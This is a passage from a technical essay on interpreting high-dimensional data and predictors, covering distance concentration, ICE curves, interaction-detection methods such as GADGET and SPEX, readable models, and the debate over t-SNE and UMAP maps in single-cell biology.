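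Beyer and colleagues proved a more general result for a fixed number of points. If the variance of the distances, divided by their squared mean, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, then the farthest point almost certainly ends up within any chosen percentage of the nearest point's distance.

The effect appears well before a thousand dimensions. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

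Changing the distance measure helps a little. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim's *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001) studies the *relative contrast*, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For uniform data, it falls in proportion to 1/√*p*. In the paper's formula, Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each feature, gives about 29% more contrast than Euclidean distance. It also gave the higher contrast in 97% of trials with ten points in 20 dimensions. But the contrast still falls at the same rate, so adding features soon cancels the advantage.

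When distances are this similar, a small amount of noise can change which house is nearest to which. A point slightly closer than usual to the centre of the data can also become the nearest neighbour of many others, even though it is far from all of them. This is a problem for t-SNE and UMAP, which build their maps from near neighbours.

### When real data are simpler

Real features are usually related, which can make these geometric problems much less severe. The *intrinsic dimension* of a data set is roughly how many numbers it takes to locate a point within the data, which can be fewer than the number of features. In one simulation, Beyer and colleagues computed all of each point's features from two random numbers. Even with 100 features, the contrast between near and far points was about the same as in two dimensions.

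Correlation alone isn't enough to preserve contrast, though. In another simulation, every feature was correlated with every other, but each also added new randomness, and contrast fell almost as fast as it did with independent features.

*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) mentions some evidence that real data often have low intrinsic dimension. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case based on the cases closest to it, are still reasonably accurate on many high-dimensional data sets. They would do no better than chance if distances had become meaningless. Low intrinsic dimension is one possible explanation for their accuracy.

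Not all data are like this. Beyer and colleagues tried to estimate the intrinsic dimension of their two real data sets and couldn't, because the points were too scattered. The same technique worked on artificial data with about as many points as the real data, 100 features and a true dimension of 2, which it estimated as 1.6. They concluded that the real data were inherently high-dimensional, but allowed that the technique might not suit those data.

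Nearest neighbours can be meaningful even when distances are similar. Suppose the averages of two groups of houses differ by 0.3 standard deviations in every feature. With 1,000 features, the squared distance between two houses averages 2,000 within a group and 2,090 between groups, with a spread of about 90. With 10,000 features, the averages are 20,000 and 20,900, with a spread of about 290. The between-group average is 4.5% larger in both cases, but the gap grows from about one times the spread to about three times. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) finds the same effect for single points. Contrast can fall to zero while the nearest neighbour of a noisy point is still very likely to be its true neighbour, if the real differences grow fast enough as features are added.

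Irrelevant features have the opposite effect. If the groups differ by two standard deviations in each of ten features and not at all in the rest, the gap in squared distance is 40 regardless of the total number of features. That gap is over four times the spread with only those ten features, but less than half the spread with 1,000 features in total. Adding features therefore helps if most of them carry a little information about the groups, and hurts if most are noise. The map of European genotypes benefited from many small differences between groups, although PCA also gave more weight to the informative directions.

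Low intrinsic dimension helps dimensionality reduction maps more than ICE curves. If two numbers determine all 100 features, changing one feature and leaving the other 99 alone produces a case that could not occur. An ICE curve for such data would be almost entirely extrapolation.

A better defense of curves is that a fitted predictor may use few interactions. In a boosted model whose trees make at most two splits on the way to a prediction, each tree can combine only two features, however many there are. In a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues detected interactions for only 12, which would leave 66 pairs to look at instead of 1,596.

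This reply is most convincing for tables in which each column means something by itself. It is less convincing for images, where a single pixel carries little information and a network has to combine many pixels to recognise anything. Analysts can't assume that a predictor has few interactions, and checking by eye would again require half a million plots.

### Predictors simple enough to read

Rudin and others would avoid the search by fitting a predictor that people can read. People can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two, so for tabular data Rudin often favours *sparse* models, which have few parts.

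One of Rudin's example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of the factors wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 factors will contain at least one error.

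The algorithm that produced the rules minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took under a minute for the Florida data.

The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence against complex predictors because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The example is a good argument against using a secret score, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a random forest.

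A less drastic option is an additive predictor with extra terms for a few chosen pairs, like the term for size and location in the toy house table. With 57 features and ten pairs, 57 curves and ten heat maps describe the predictor completely, apart from the constant, and involve no averaging that could hide something. A popular version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which learns the curves and heat maps by boosting. But a predictor of this form can't represent an interaction among three features. For the product of three features above, its best prediction is always zero.

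*Beyond Additive Decompositions*, published in June 2026, proposes multiplying curves instead of adding them. Suppose a predictor prices a house at 2,000 per square metre, times 1.5 if the location is good. An extra square metre adds 3,000 in a good location and 2,000 in a bad one, so size and location interact. Multiplying one curve for size by one for location still describes the rule completely. A function that is a product of one-feature functions is called *separable*.

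The proposed method, *Tensor Separation Learning*, adds up several stages, each of which is the difference between two such products:

$$
f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\left(\lambda_\ell \prod_{j=1}^{p} g_{\ell j}(x_j) \;-\; \mu_\ell \prod_{j=1}^{p} h_{\ell j}(x_j)\right)
$$

All the functions *g* and *h* are positive, so increasing one of them always increases the product it belongs to. A partial dependence plot of each product separately has exactly the right shape, because positive factors can't cancel.

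Two stages with a total of 12 curves can reproduce the product of three features exactly, but it is unclear whether anyone could work out the rule by looking at those curves. Each stage needs two curves per feature, so a two-stage predictor with 57 features has 228 curves.

The usual objection to readable predictors is that they lose accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman made this argument in 2001, and Goldstein and colleagues cited it to explain why plots of black boxes are needed. The experiments in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* give some idea of how much accuracy is lost. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean squared error) on four of the data sets, with the best of three black-box tree methods in the last column. Lower is better, and the units differ between rows.

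| Data | EBM | Separable, up to 2 stages | Separable, up to 10 stages | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 48,866 | 54,558 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 1,136 | 624 | 369 |
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 0.98 |

The EBM's error was 9% higher than the best black box's for California house prices and almost five times as high for the auction data. On the other two data sets, a readable predictor did best. Social mobility suits the separable method because earlier research found that its factors multiply together.

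Across all 27 data sets, the new method was the most accurate readable predictor on five, the EBM on five and an older separable method on 13. These results come from a single training-test split of each data set, so small differences may be due to chance. The experiments also left out tables with more than 480,000 entries. A table with 1,000 features could therefore have had at most 480 rows, so the results are weak evidence about the cases that worry sceptics most.

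Different sets of curves can give almost the same predictions in a separable predictor, and refitting the method to resampled data can change the curves noticeably. The curves accurately describe the fitted predictor, but a reader should be cautious about using them to learn about the process behind the data. The paper also acknowledges that EBMs are still the better choice when the true relationship is mostly additive.

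Rudin considers the loss of accuracy largely a myth for tables with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting those improved accuracy significantly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they don't know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose.

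The auction data show that the loss can be large even for tabular problems. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) makes a narrower, safer claim that simple models can match black boxes when they use a small number of carefully engineered features. Rudin admits that choosing such features takes time and expertise. Rudin also grants that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though some of those networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy.

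Building a readable predictor doesn't help someone who has to understand an existing black box, such as an applicant refused a loan by a bank's secret model. And an additive predictor that uses 1,000 features still has 1,000 curves, which is too many to look at, so a person or an algorithm has to decide which features to leave out.

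## The case for letting an algorithm choose the plots

People are good at judging the shape of a curve but bad at searching through many plots. A computer can score every feature or pair of features, so that people only have to look at the few plots with the highest scores. This makes sense if the scores pick out the right plots.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic compares the predictor with the sum of two partial dependence functions, one for feature *j* and one for all the other features together. If feature *j* has no interactions, *f* is exactly that sum. With all three functions shifted to have a mean of zero, the statistic is:

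$$
H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[f(x_i) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\right]^2}{\sum_i f(x_i)^2}
$$

In the ICE example, the sign of *X*₃ decides whether *X*₂ has a slope of 5 or −5. The partial dependence on *X*₂ is zero, and the partial dependence on *X*₁ and *X*₃ together is 0.2*X*₁. That leaves a remainder of ±5*X*₂, which has a variance of 25/3:

$$
H_2^2 = \frac{25/3}{25/3 + 0.04/3} = \frac{25}{25.04} \approx 0.998
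$$

*X*₃ also scores 0.998, and *X*₁ scores 0. A second version of the statistic compares the heat map for two features with the sum of their separate curves. It gives 1 for the pair *X*₂ and *X*₃ and 0 for the other pairs, so it identifies *X*₃ as the feature that interacts with *X*₂ without any colouring. The first version also detects the three-feature product that leaves every pair plot flat, and gives each feature in it a score of 1.

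According to Herbinger and colleagues, nobody knows what value of the statistic counts as high. In their simulations with 300 and 500 rows, even a feature with no effect on the outcome scored above zero. The statistic also relies on partial dependence, so if *f* predicts erratically for unrealistic houses, the score may be high because of an interaction that affects no real house.

*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) proves that the pairwise *H*² also depends on how strongly each feature acts alone. Suppose *f* is *ax*₁ + *ax*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, with both features uniform between −1 and 1. *H*² is 0.14 when *a* is 1 and 0.94 when *a* is 0.1, although the interaction is the same. Ranking pairs by this score can therefore put a weak interaction between unimportant features above a strong one between important features.

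Computing the scores is also slow. With 1,000 rows, the heat map for one pair takes a million runs of *f*, so scoring all pairs of 1,000 features would take about 500 billion runs. Analysts usually work with a small sample of rows, or score single features first and examine pairs only among the top few.

### Sorting the curves into groups

A high score is a reason to look at *X*₂, but the feature's average curve is still flat. Another approach is to group ICE curves that are similar enough to average.

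VINE (visual interaction effects), which Britton proposed in 2019, does this by first clustering the curves for one feature by slope. For each cluster, it then finds the cut on another feature that best separates the cluster's cases from the rest. Finally, it merges clusters whose cuts are nearly the same. In the ICE example, the rising and falling curves would form two clusters, and a cut at *X*₃ = 0 would separate them.

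VINE forms the clusters before looking for rules to describe them, so there may be no simple rule that fits. The user also has to choose the number of clusters. In a simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, two clusters gave a sensible result. When they started with five, VINE merged them into three, and two of those three still contained curves with different shapes.

REPID (regional effect plots with implicit interaction detection) groups curves only by cutting on another feature, and chooses the cut that makes the curves within each group most alike. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on data in which one feature had a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two others. The first of those two accounts for exactly 80% of the variation in slope and the second for 20%. When applied to a random forest fitted to 500 rows, REPID found the four groups and attributed 83.5% of the variation to the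 first feature and 14% to the second.

They also applied REPID to a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. On average, the predicted chance of survival fell with age until about 20 and then flattened. REPID showed that it fell sharply for men in the middle and lower classes, but was high at every age for upper-class women and for women in the other classes who had paid a high fare. Splitting the curves into these groups reduced the variation in their shape by 64%.

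### GADGET's loss and search

REPID has to start again for each feature, and usually finds different groups each time. GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) looks for one set of groups that works for several features at once. It can use ICE curves, accumulated local effects or SHAP values. With ICE curves, it first subtracts each curve's own average height, so that only differences in shape remain. Write *h* for a curve after this step, *A* for a group of rows and *S* for the features of interest. The loss is:

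$$
\begin{aligned}
L_j(A, v) &= \sum_{i \in A}\left(h_{ij}(v) - \bar{h}_{j,A}(v)\right)^2, \qquad R_j(A) = \sum_{v} L_j(A, v) \\
I(z, t) &= \sum_{j \in S}\left[R_j(A_{z \le t}) + R_j(A_{z > t})\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

*L* measures how far the curves in a group lie from their average at one value *v* of feature *j*, and *R* adds this up over the whole curve. *I* is the total that remains after a cut on feature *z* at the value *t*. The search then works like an ordinary decision tree:

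1. Choose the features of interest and the features on which to cut.
2. Try every cut on every one of those features, and compute *I* for each.
3. Keep the cut with the smallest *I*.
4. Repeat within each part until the groups are too small, the tree is too deep, or another cut would bring too little improvement.

Take four new cases from the ICE example, with *X*₁ and *X*₃ equal to (−0.6, 0.7), (−0.3, −0.2), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.4). Their curves for *X*₂ have slopes of 5, −5, 5 and −5. At *X*₂ = −1, 0 and 1, each curve lies 5, 0 and 5 away from the flat average, which adds 50 to the loss, so *R* starts at 200. These are the possible cuts:

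| Cut | Slopes in the two parts | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ between −0.6 and −0.3 | 5 and −5, 5, −5 | 133 |
| X₁ between −0.3 and 0.5 | 5, −5 and 5, −5 | 200 |
| X₁ between 0.5 and 0.8 | 5, −5, 5 and −5 | 133 |
| X₃ between −0.4 and −0.2 | −5 and −5, 5, 5 | 133 |
| X₃ between −0.2 and 0.4 | −5, −5 and 5, 5 | 0 |
| X₃ between 0.4 and 0.7 | −5, −5, 5 and 5 | 133 |

GADGET chooses the cut on *X*₃ that leaves no loss. On a similar rule learned by a neural network from 500 rows, Herbinger and colleagues found that a single cut at −0.003 removed 99% of the variation. They also proved that if the analyst allows cuts on every interacting feature, enough cuts bring the loss to zero. That could take very many groups, so in practice analysts stop early and accept some remaining variation.

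The method can also detect nested interactions, which are hard to find by colouring. In another simulation, one feature's slope depended on up to three others, in a branching pattern. When applied to a boosted model, GADGET with ICE curves found the right features at the second and third levels of the tree in 90% of 30 runs.

### The PINT permutation test

Curves fitted to noisy data always differ a little, so *R* has the same problem as the H-statistic: how large must it be to matter? Herbinger and colleagues answer this with PINT (permutation-based interaction detection), which works as follows:

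1. Shuffle the outcome column, so that the outcomes no longer have any connection to the features.
2. Fit the same kind of predictor to the shuffled data and compute *R* for every feature.
3. Repeat this, for instance 200 times.
4. Keep a feature if its *R* in the real predictor exceeds about 95% of its shuffled values.

Shuffling leaves the correlations between features intact, so it shows how much variation a learning algorithm produces from correlated features and noise alone. In a test with one near-copy of an interacting feature, PINT correctly rejected the copy, while the H-statistic gave it a score high enough that an analyst might have accepted it.

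Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal statistical test, because shuffling removes every effect, including the single-feature effects that a real predictor without interactions would still have. When no feature had any effect, PINT's false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, and it fell towards zero as the true interaction got stronger. The rate can be higher if features depend strongly on each other and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true one.

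A 5% false-positive rate would still produce around 50 false alarms among 1,000 features with no effects. PINT also requires the training data and 200 refits, so it is impractical for very large networks and impossible for someone who can only query the predictor.

### Bike rentals, spam and COMPAS

Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest to hourly bike rentals, using ten features for the time and the weather. PINT kept only the hour and whether the day was a working day. GADGET then split the data once, into working and non-working days, which removed 88% of the interaction-related variation for those two features. The two resulting curves for hour show a pattern that the single average curve hides. On working days, the curve peaks at rush hour and dips around noon and in the afternoon, while on other days it does roughly the opposite.

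The spam data are a harder test, with 4,601 emails and 57 features. The random forest misclassified 4.8% of emails. The researchers first dropped the features with *R* values near zero, which left 30, and then used PINT to reduce these to 12. GADGET divided the emails into five groups, which removed 67% of the interaction-related variation for the 12 features.

Herbinger and colleagues describe this as a reduction from 57 plots to 12, but those 12 plots can contain up to 60 curves, because each feature can have a different curve in each of the five groups. The averages also still hide a third of the variation. The main benefit is that the analyst knows which features to look at and how much the plots leave out, which they would not learn from browsing ICE plots.

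In a third example, the search found a pattern that an auditor who looked only at the overall plots would probably have missed. The researchers trained a predictor to imitate COMPAS risk ratings for 3,373 defendants. On average, ethnicity and gender made only a slight difference to the predicted risk. GADGET split the data by age and then by prior crimes, and the differences were larger in two of the four resulting groups, people over 32 with many prior crimes and younger people with few. This result describes the imitation and may not hold for COMPAS itself.

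### FINCH and explanations for one case

People often want to understand a single prediction, and groups chosen for the whole data set may not suit it. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) describes a tool that starts from one case and adds features one at a time. For a winter weekend in the bike data, it first draws the average prediction for each hour across all the data, then redraws the curve using only weekends, and then only winter weekends. At each step, it ranks the remaining features by how strongly they interact with those already chosen, and the user picks the next one.

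FINCH uses only real data points, so it never runs the predictor on impossible cases. It can also plot the recorded outcomes next to the predictions. In the Titanic data, this comparison showed that the model underestimated the survival of 30-year-old women.

The disadvantage is that a FINCH curve for size includes the effect of the extra rooms in larger houses. Friedman rejected averages over real cases for the same reason. Adding the number of rooms as the next feature helps, but the curve then depends on the few houses whose size is unusual for their number of rooms.

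Matching rows also become scarce quickly as features are added. FINCH uses at least the 5% of cases most similar to the chosen one, and never fewer than 50. With 10,000 rows and evenly split yes-or-no features, only about 313 rows match on five features, so FINCH's minimum of 500 must include some that don't match. The tool plots the make-up of each subset so that users can check this. Five machine-learning experts tried FINCH and rated its usability highly, but all five struggled with the view that separates a feature's own effect from its interactions.

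### Combining maps and curves

Dimensionality reduction can also help choose or simplify curves, for example by mapping the ICE curves themselves. A curve evaluated at 20 values is a list of 20 numbers, so PCA can turn each curve into a dot on the map. In the ICE example, the centred curves for *X*₂ would form two spots, one for rising lines and one for falling lines. The curves for *X*₃ would spread out along a line, because the size of their jump depends on *X*₂.

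Plotting each curve as a dot on a map avoids thousands of overlapping lines, and a rare group of unusual curves may stand out. The data to be reduced has as many dimensions as there are points on each curve, however many features the predictor has. But the map hides the curves' shapes, so the analyst has to plot a few curves from each part of it to see them. The map also doesn't show which feature causes the grouping, so the analyst must still colour the dots or search for a cut, as VINE does. A predictor with 1,000 features would also need a separate map for each one.

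The other way is to vary the data along a principal component instead of one feature. For a house with standardised features *z* and an axis with loadings *a*, the curve is:

$$
g_i(t) = f(z_i + t\,a)
$$

Each step along the bigness axis from the PCA example adds 0.71 standard deviations to both size and number of rooms, so a house gains rooms as it grows. This is more realistic than adding space alone. A few curves for the leading components might also replace hundreds of curves for single features. Kleinau and colleagues mention work by Seedorff and Brown that uses PCA to combine features for explanations.

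However, the curve no longer separates the effects of individual features. If one predictor adds 100,000 per standard deviation of size and another adds 100,000 per standard deviation of rooms, both have a slope of about 71,000 along the bigness axis. If a prediction rises with size and falls equally with rooms, its curve along that axis is flat. The curve can also pass through impossible cases, such as a house with half a garage, when the data are curved or contain categories. An analyst who looks only at the leading components will miss a predictor's dependence on low-variance directions, as Jolliffe warned.

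### Searching for interactions in language models

In a language model, the features can be the words of a prompt, and the simplest way to change one is to mask it. Suppose a model scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" at 2, where positive numbers mean praise. Masking either "never" or "fails" changes the score to −2, and masking both restores it to 2. The two words interact strongly, even though masking either one has no effect when averaged over whether the other is masked.

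With *n* words, there are 2^*n* ways to mask a prompt and equally many possible interactions. The Fourier transform writes the output as a sum with one coefficient for each combination of words:

$$
f(M) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|M \cap T|}\,F(T)
$$

Here *M* is the set of masked words, and *F*(*T*) is the strength of the interaction among the words in *T*. In the example, the coefficient for "never" and "fails" together is 2 and the rest are zero.

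*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds the large coefficients without trying every combination. It masks words in patterns designed so that each set of outputs gives sums of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the patterns flips that coefficient's sign in a sequence that identifies the words it involves, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line. The method handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

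In one test, answering a question required facts from three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked the combination of those three as the most important three-way interaction. In another, GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a modified trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

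SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a prompt with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination of words matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and extracts the interactions from the trees.

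Both methods depend on assumptions about the model. SPEX can fail if there are many important interactions. ProxySPEX does worse when a large interaction has no smaller ones within it. The product of three features is an extreme case because it has a single non-zero coefficient. This suits SPEX but not trees that choose one split at a time.

The results can also be hard to use. On two tasks, Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of their full set, and each set explains only one input. Both papers say that interactions are difficult for people to interpret and need better visualisation. These methods find interactions at a scale no person could search, but someone still has to choose which ones to plot and draw them.

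### Letting an agent tune the map

Drawing a map also requires choosing settings, such as the perplexity in t-SNE. In *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent*, Susam and Mu (2026) used a language model to choose them. Their system draws a map and sends the model the picture, the coordinates and several quality measures. These include the *silhouette score*, which measures how well separated given clusters are on a scale from −1 to 1. The model describes the map's faults, scores the map out of ten and recommends new settings. The system then redraws the map and repeats the process up to ten times.

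One study tested three language models on two sets of human kidney cells, using t-SNE, UMAP and a related method called PaCMAP. In one run, the language model flagged that t-SNE had placed one type of immune cell away from the other immune cells. The model then raised the perplexity from 30 to 80 and changed three other settings, and the next map kept the immune cells together. Four experts checked 2,833 of the models' statements and judged 88.5% fully correct. Most of the errors occurred when the models compared cluster trees for the original data with those for the map.

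The effect on the maps was smaller. On a score that combined the quality measures, the agent beat random search in three of six comparisons and lost in the other three, although it usually tried fewer maps. The experts also ranked maps without knowing how the settings had been chosen:

| Method | Default settings | Random search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| UMAP | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.88 |
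| PaCMAP | 1.46 | 2.58 | 1.62 |

These are average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The agent clearly improved t-SNE, but for UMAP and PaCMAP the experts slightly preferred the defaults.

The agent's judgement also depends on how it weights the quality measures. When Susam and Mu asked the models to set these weights, one gave the silhouette score 0.35 and another gave it 0.25. A high weight favours maps that separate the cell types people have already labelled, which could hide a gradual transition between them. An analyst who uses such an agent should report the weights and not treat clear separation on the final map as independent evidence for the labels.

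### What a filter can miss

Selection procedures summarise many cases in one number, so they can miss interactions that affect only a few. Suppose *f* is 5*X*₂ for 99% of cases and −5*X*₂ for the remaining 1%. The H-statistic for *X*₂ is then *H*² = 0.04. A predictor with a slope of 4 for half the cases and 6 for the other half also scores 0.04, although its effect never changes direction. If the 1% are patients whom a treatment harms, the first interaction matters far more.

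GADGET has the same weakness. Herbinger and colleagues say it works well when interactions are "not overly local". In the spam example, they required at least 100 emails in each group, so an unusual set of 46 emails, or 1% of the data, could not have had its own curve. A full ICE plot would at least include a line for each of those emails. One safeguard is to rank the cases as well as the features and look at the curves furthest from their group's average.

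A search that makes one cut at a time can also fail even when the interaction affects everyone. For the product of three features, cutting on *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone sorts the curves for *x*₁ no better than colouring by one of them, so REPID finds no improvement and stops. GADGET can overcome this if all three are features of interest, because it may cut on *x*₁, which simplifies the problem for the other two.

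The first filter can exclude a feature that helps explain another feature's curves. In the bike data, PINT rejected temperature, but the researchers thought from their own knowledge that it might matter and added it back. GADGET then split the working days by temperature, which removed a further 15% of the variation in the curves for hour, while temperature's own curves hardly changed.

Equally accurate predictors can also produce different lists of plots. Suppose a good location raises the price per square metre in one predictor and the price per room in another. Larger homes tend to have more rooms, so both may predict prices about equally well, but a filter would select size for one and rooms for the other. Each list correctly describes its own predictor, but someone who wants to learn about the housing market should run the filter on several good predictors and give more weight to interactions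 that keep appearing.

One of Herbinger and colleagues' simulations suggests how unstable the choice can be. They generated 30 datasets from a rule in which *X*₃ reverses the effect of *X*₁, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two, and fitted a neural network to each. The networks had almost the same accuracy. With ICE curves, GADGET made its first cut on *X*₃ in 70% of the runs and on *X*₁ in the rest. With accumulated local effects, which use only small changes around real data points, it made the first cut on *X*₃ every time.

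## Can a flat map keep neighbourhoods, clusters and distances?

Critics and defenders of t-SNE and UMAP agree that flat maps distort distances, but disagree about whether the maps keep enough of the neighbourhoods and clusters to be worth drawing. Most of the argument concerns single-cell biology, where the data is a table with a row for each cell and a column for the activity of each of thousands of genes. Biologists use maps of these tables to look for cell types, and the maps have become a standard figure in their papers.

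### The elephant

The best-known criticism is Chari and Pachter's *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023). They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map, using the *Jaccard distance*, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. For two lists of 30 that share *s* cells, the distance is 1 − *s*/(60 − *s*). The average was consistently above 0.7 for t-SNE and UMAP. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 cells, so the maps lost more than half of a typical cell's neighbours. Reducing the data to 50 dimensions with PCA, the usual first step, also lost many neighbours, so the reduction to two dimensions was not the only cause.

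The maps preserved the arrangement of cell types no better. For each type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data. In a set of mouse embryo cells, they found over 2.5 million small groups in which every pair of cells was equally far apart. Some groups were tighter than others, but they all looked equally scattered on a UMAP map.

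By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, 8 ln(10,000)/0.2², or about 1,842, dimensions are enough to keep all distances among any 10,000 points to within 20%. Chari and Pachter also say that 10,000 cells would need at least that many, which overstates the theory, because some data sets need far fewer. Points that already lie on a plane, for example, need only two. The measured distortions are better evidence than this number.

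Chari and Pachter give an example of how a map can lead to a wrong decision. Biologists often merge data on cells from different experiments and look at a map to check whether the merging worked. They merged two sets of pancreas cell data with two programs, MNN and Scanorama. In the full data, both programs had mixed the cells about equally well. On the UMAP maps, MNN seemed to have mixed them well and Scanorama hardly at all, so a biologist who judged by the maps would have preferred MNN for no good reason.

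Chari and Pachter built a neural network called Picasso to show how arbitrary the maps are. It arranges cells in any outline the user chooses while trying to preserve distances. They used it to draw the cells as an elephant, which preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the comparison and got the same result. But both measures concern distances, they reply, and t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve those. They added four measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, using the ten nearest neighbours for the first two:

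| Measure | What it measures | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recall | Share of a cell's neighbours on the map that are also its neighbours in the data | 15–40% | Under 5% |
| Neighbour accuracy | How often a cell's neighbours on the map have the same type as the cell | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the types are on the map | Higher by more than 0.3 | Lower |
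| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters found on the map match the types | Higher by more than 0.25 | Lower |

Recall can be low while accuracy is high. If a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map are its 11th to 20th nearest in the data, its recall is zero, but all ten may still be the same type of cell. Recall should also be compared with chance. A random arrangement of 10,000 cells would keep about 0.1% of neighbours, so a recall of 15% is far better than random, though it still misses most neighbours.

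The elephant argument therefore fails, because the elephant-shaped map mixes cell types that t-SNE and UMAP keep apart. The critics' other measurements still hold, and Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances. Neither side recommends using map coordinates for further calculations.

The cell types in these data sets came from clustering the same measurements, so the high accuracy needs a caveat. Chari and Pachter point out that popular software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and mapping, so a map on which the clusters look separate is not an independent check of them. Lause and colleagues repeated their test on simulated cells whose types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This answers the objection for the comparison of methods, but it doesn't help a biologist who has real cells and no independent labels.

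The papers also conflict on how well a cell's label can be predicted from its nearest neighbours on a map. Chari and Pachter used the 50 nearest neighbours and found that predictions were consistently worse on the maps than in more dimensions. Lause and colleagues found that the maps did as well as the full gene data or better. The two teams used different numbers of neighbours and mostly different data, which may explain the disagreement.

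### One cloud in several pieces

A map may also show clusters where there are none. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, drew 100 points from a single normal distribution with three correlated features. UMAP split the points into separate groups, and each new sample gave a different picture.

Oskolkov (2025), in *Is UMAP accurate?*, objected that the test had passed UMAP a table of distances as if it were raw data, and that 100 points might be too few. Irizarry corrected the code, and the updated post still shows an artificial split. The concern about sample size is fair, because with few points a random gap can look like a boundary, but many real tables have only a few hundred rows.

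Chari and Pachter obtained a similar result with the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The sheet can be unrolled onto a plane without distortion, but UMAP scrambled neighbours and, at some settings, split the sheet into separate pieces. Some distortion therefore comes from the algorithm rather than from the reduction to two dimensions. Oskolkov quotes van der Maaten as responding to such examples, roughly, that nobody cares about Swiss rolls if the method works on complex real data.

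In Irizarry's other example, which uses real data, UMAP put Puerto Rican and African American participants in a genetic study into two main clusters, with some people from each group in the other's cluster. On a PCA map, the same people were spread out between the European and West African participants with no clear break, as expected from mixed ancestry. Oskolkov agrees that UMAP is the wrong tool for this question, and concludes that such maps mostly show real clusters but mostly don't preserve the distances between them.

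Irizarry and De Bodt and colleagues disagree less than Irizarry's title suggests. Both consider UMAP useful for exploration, and Irizarry objects mainly to publishing the maps as results. De Bodt and colleagues defend publication too, arguing that few readers will download the data and that a map lets them examine its structure for themselves. Chari and Pachter go further than Irizarry and call the maps counterproductive even for exploration.

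### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Noah Bergam, Szymon Snoeck and Nakul Verma of Columbia University proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that clear clusters on a t-SNE map don't imply clear clusters in the data. The proofs in favour of t-SNE don't settle this question.

The proof depends on how t-SNE converts distances to affinities. Write *d* for the distance between two points, and add the same constant *c* to every squared distance:

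$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{j|i} &= \frac{\exp\left(-(d_{ij}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-(d_{ik}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2\right)} \\
&= \frac{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\,\exp\left(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}
= \frac{\exp\left(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}
\end{aligned}
$$

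Every term in the fraction contains the factor with *c*, so it cancels. This happens at any width σ, so the chosen perplexity still gives the same width. Once t-SNE has its starting layout, it uses only the affinities from the data, and these haven't changed.

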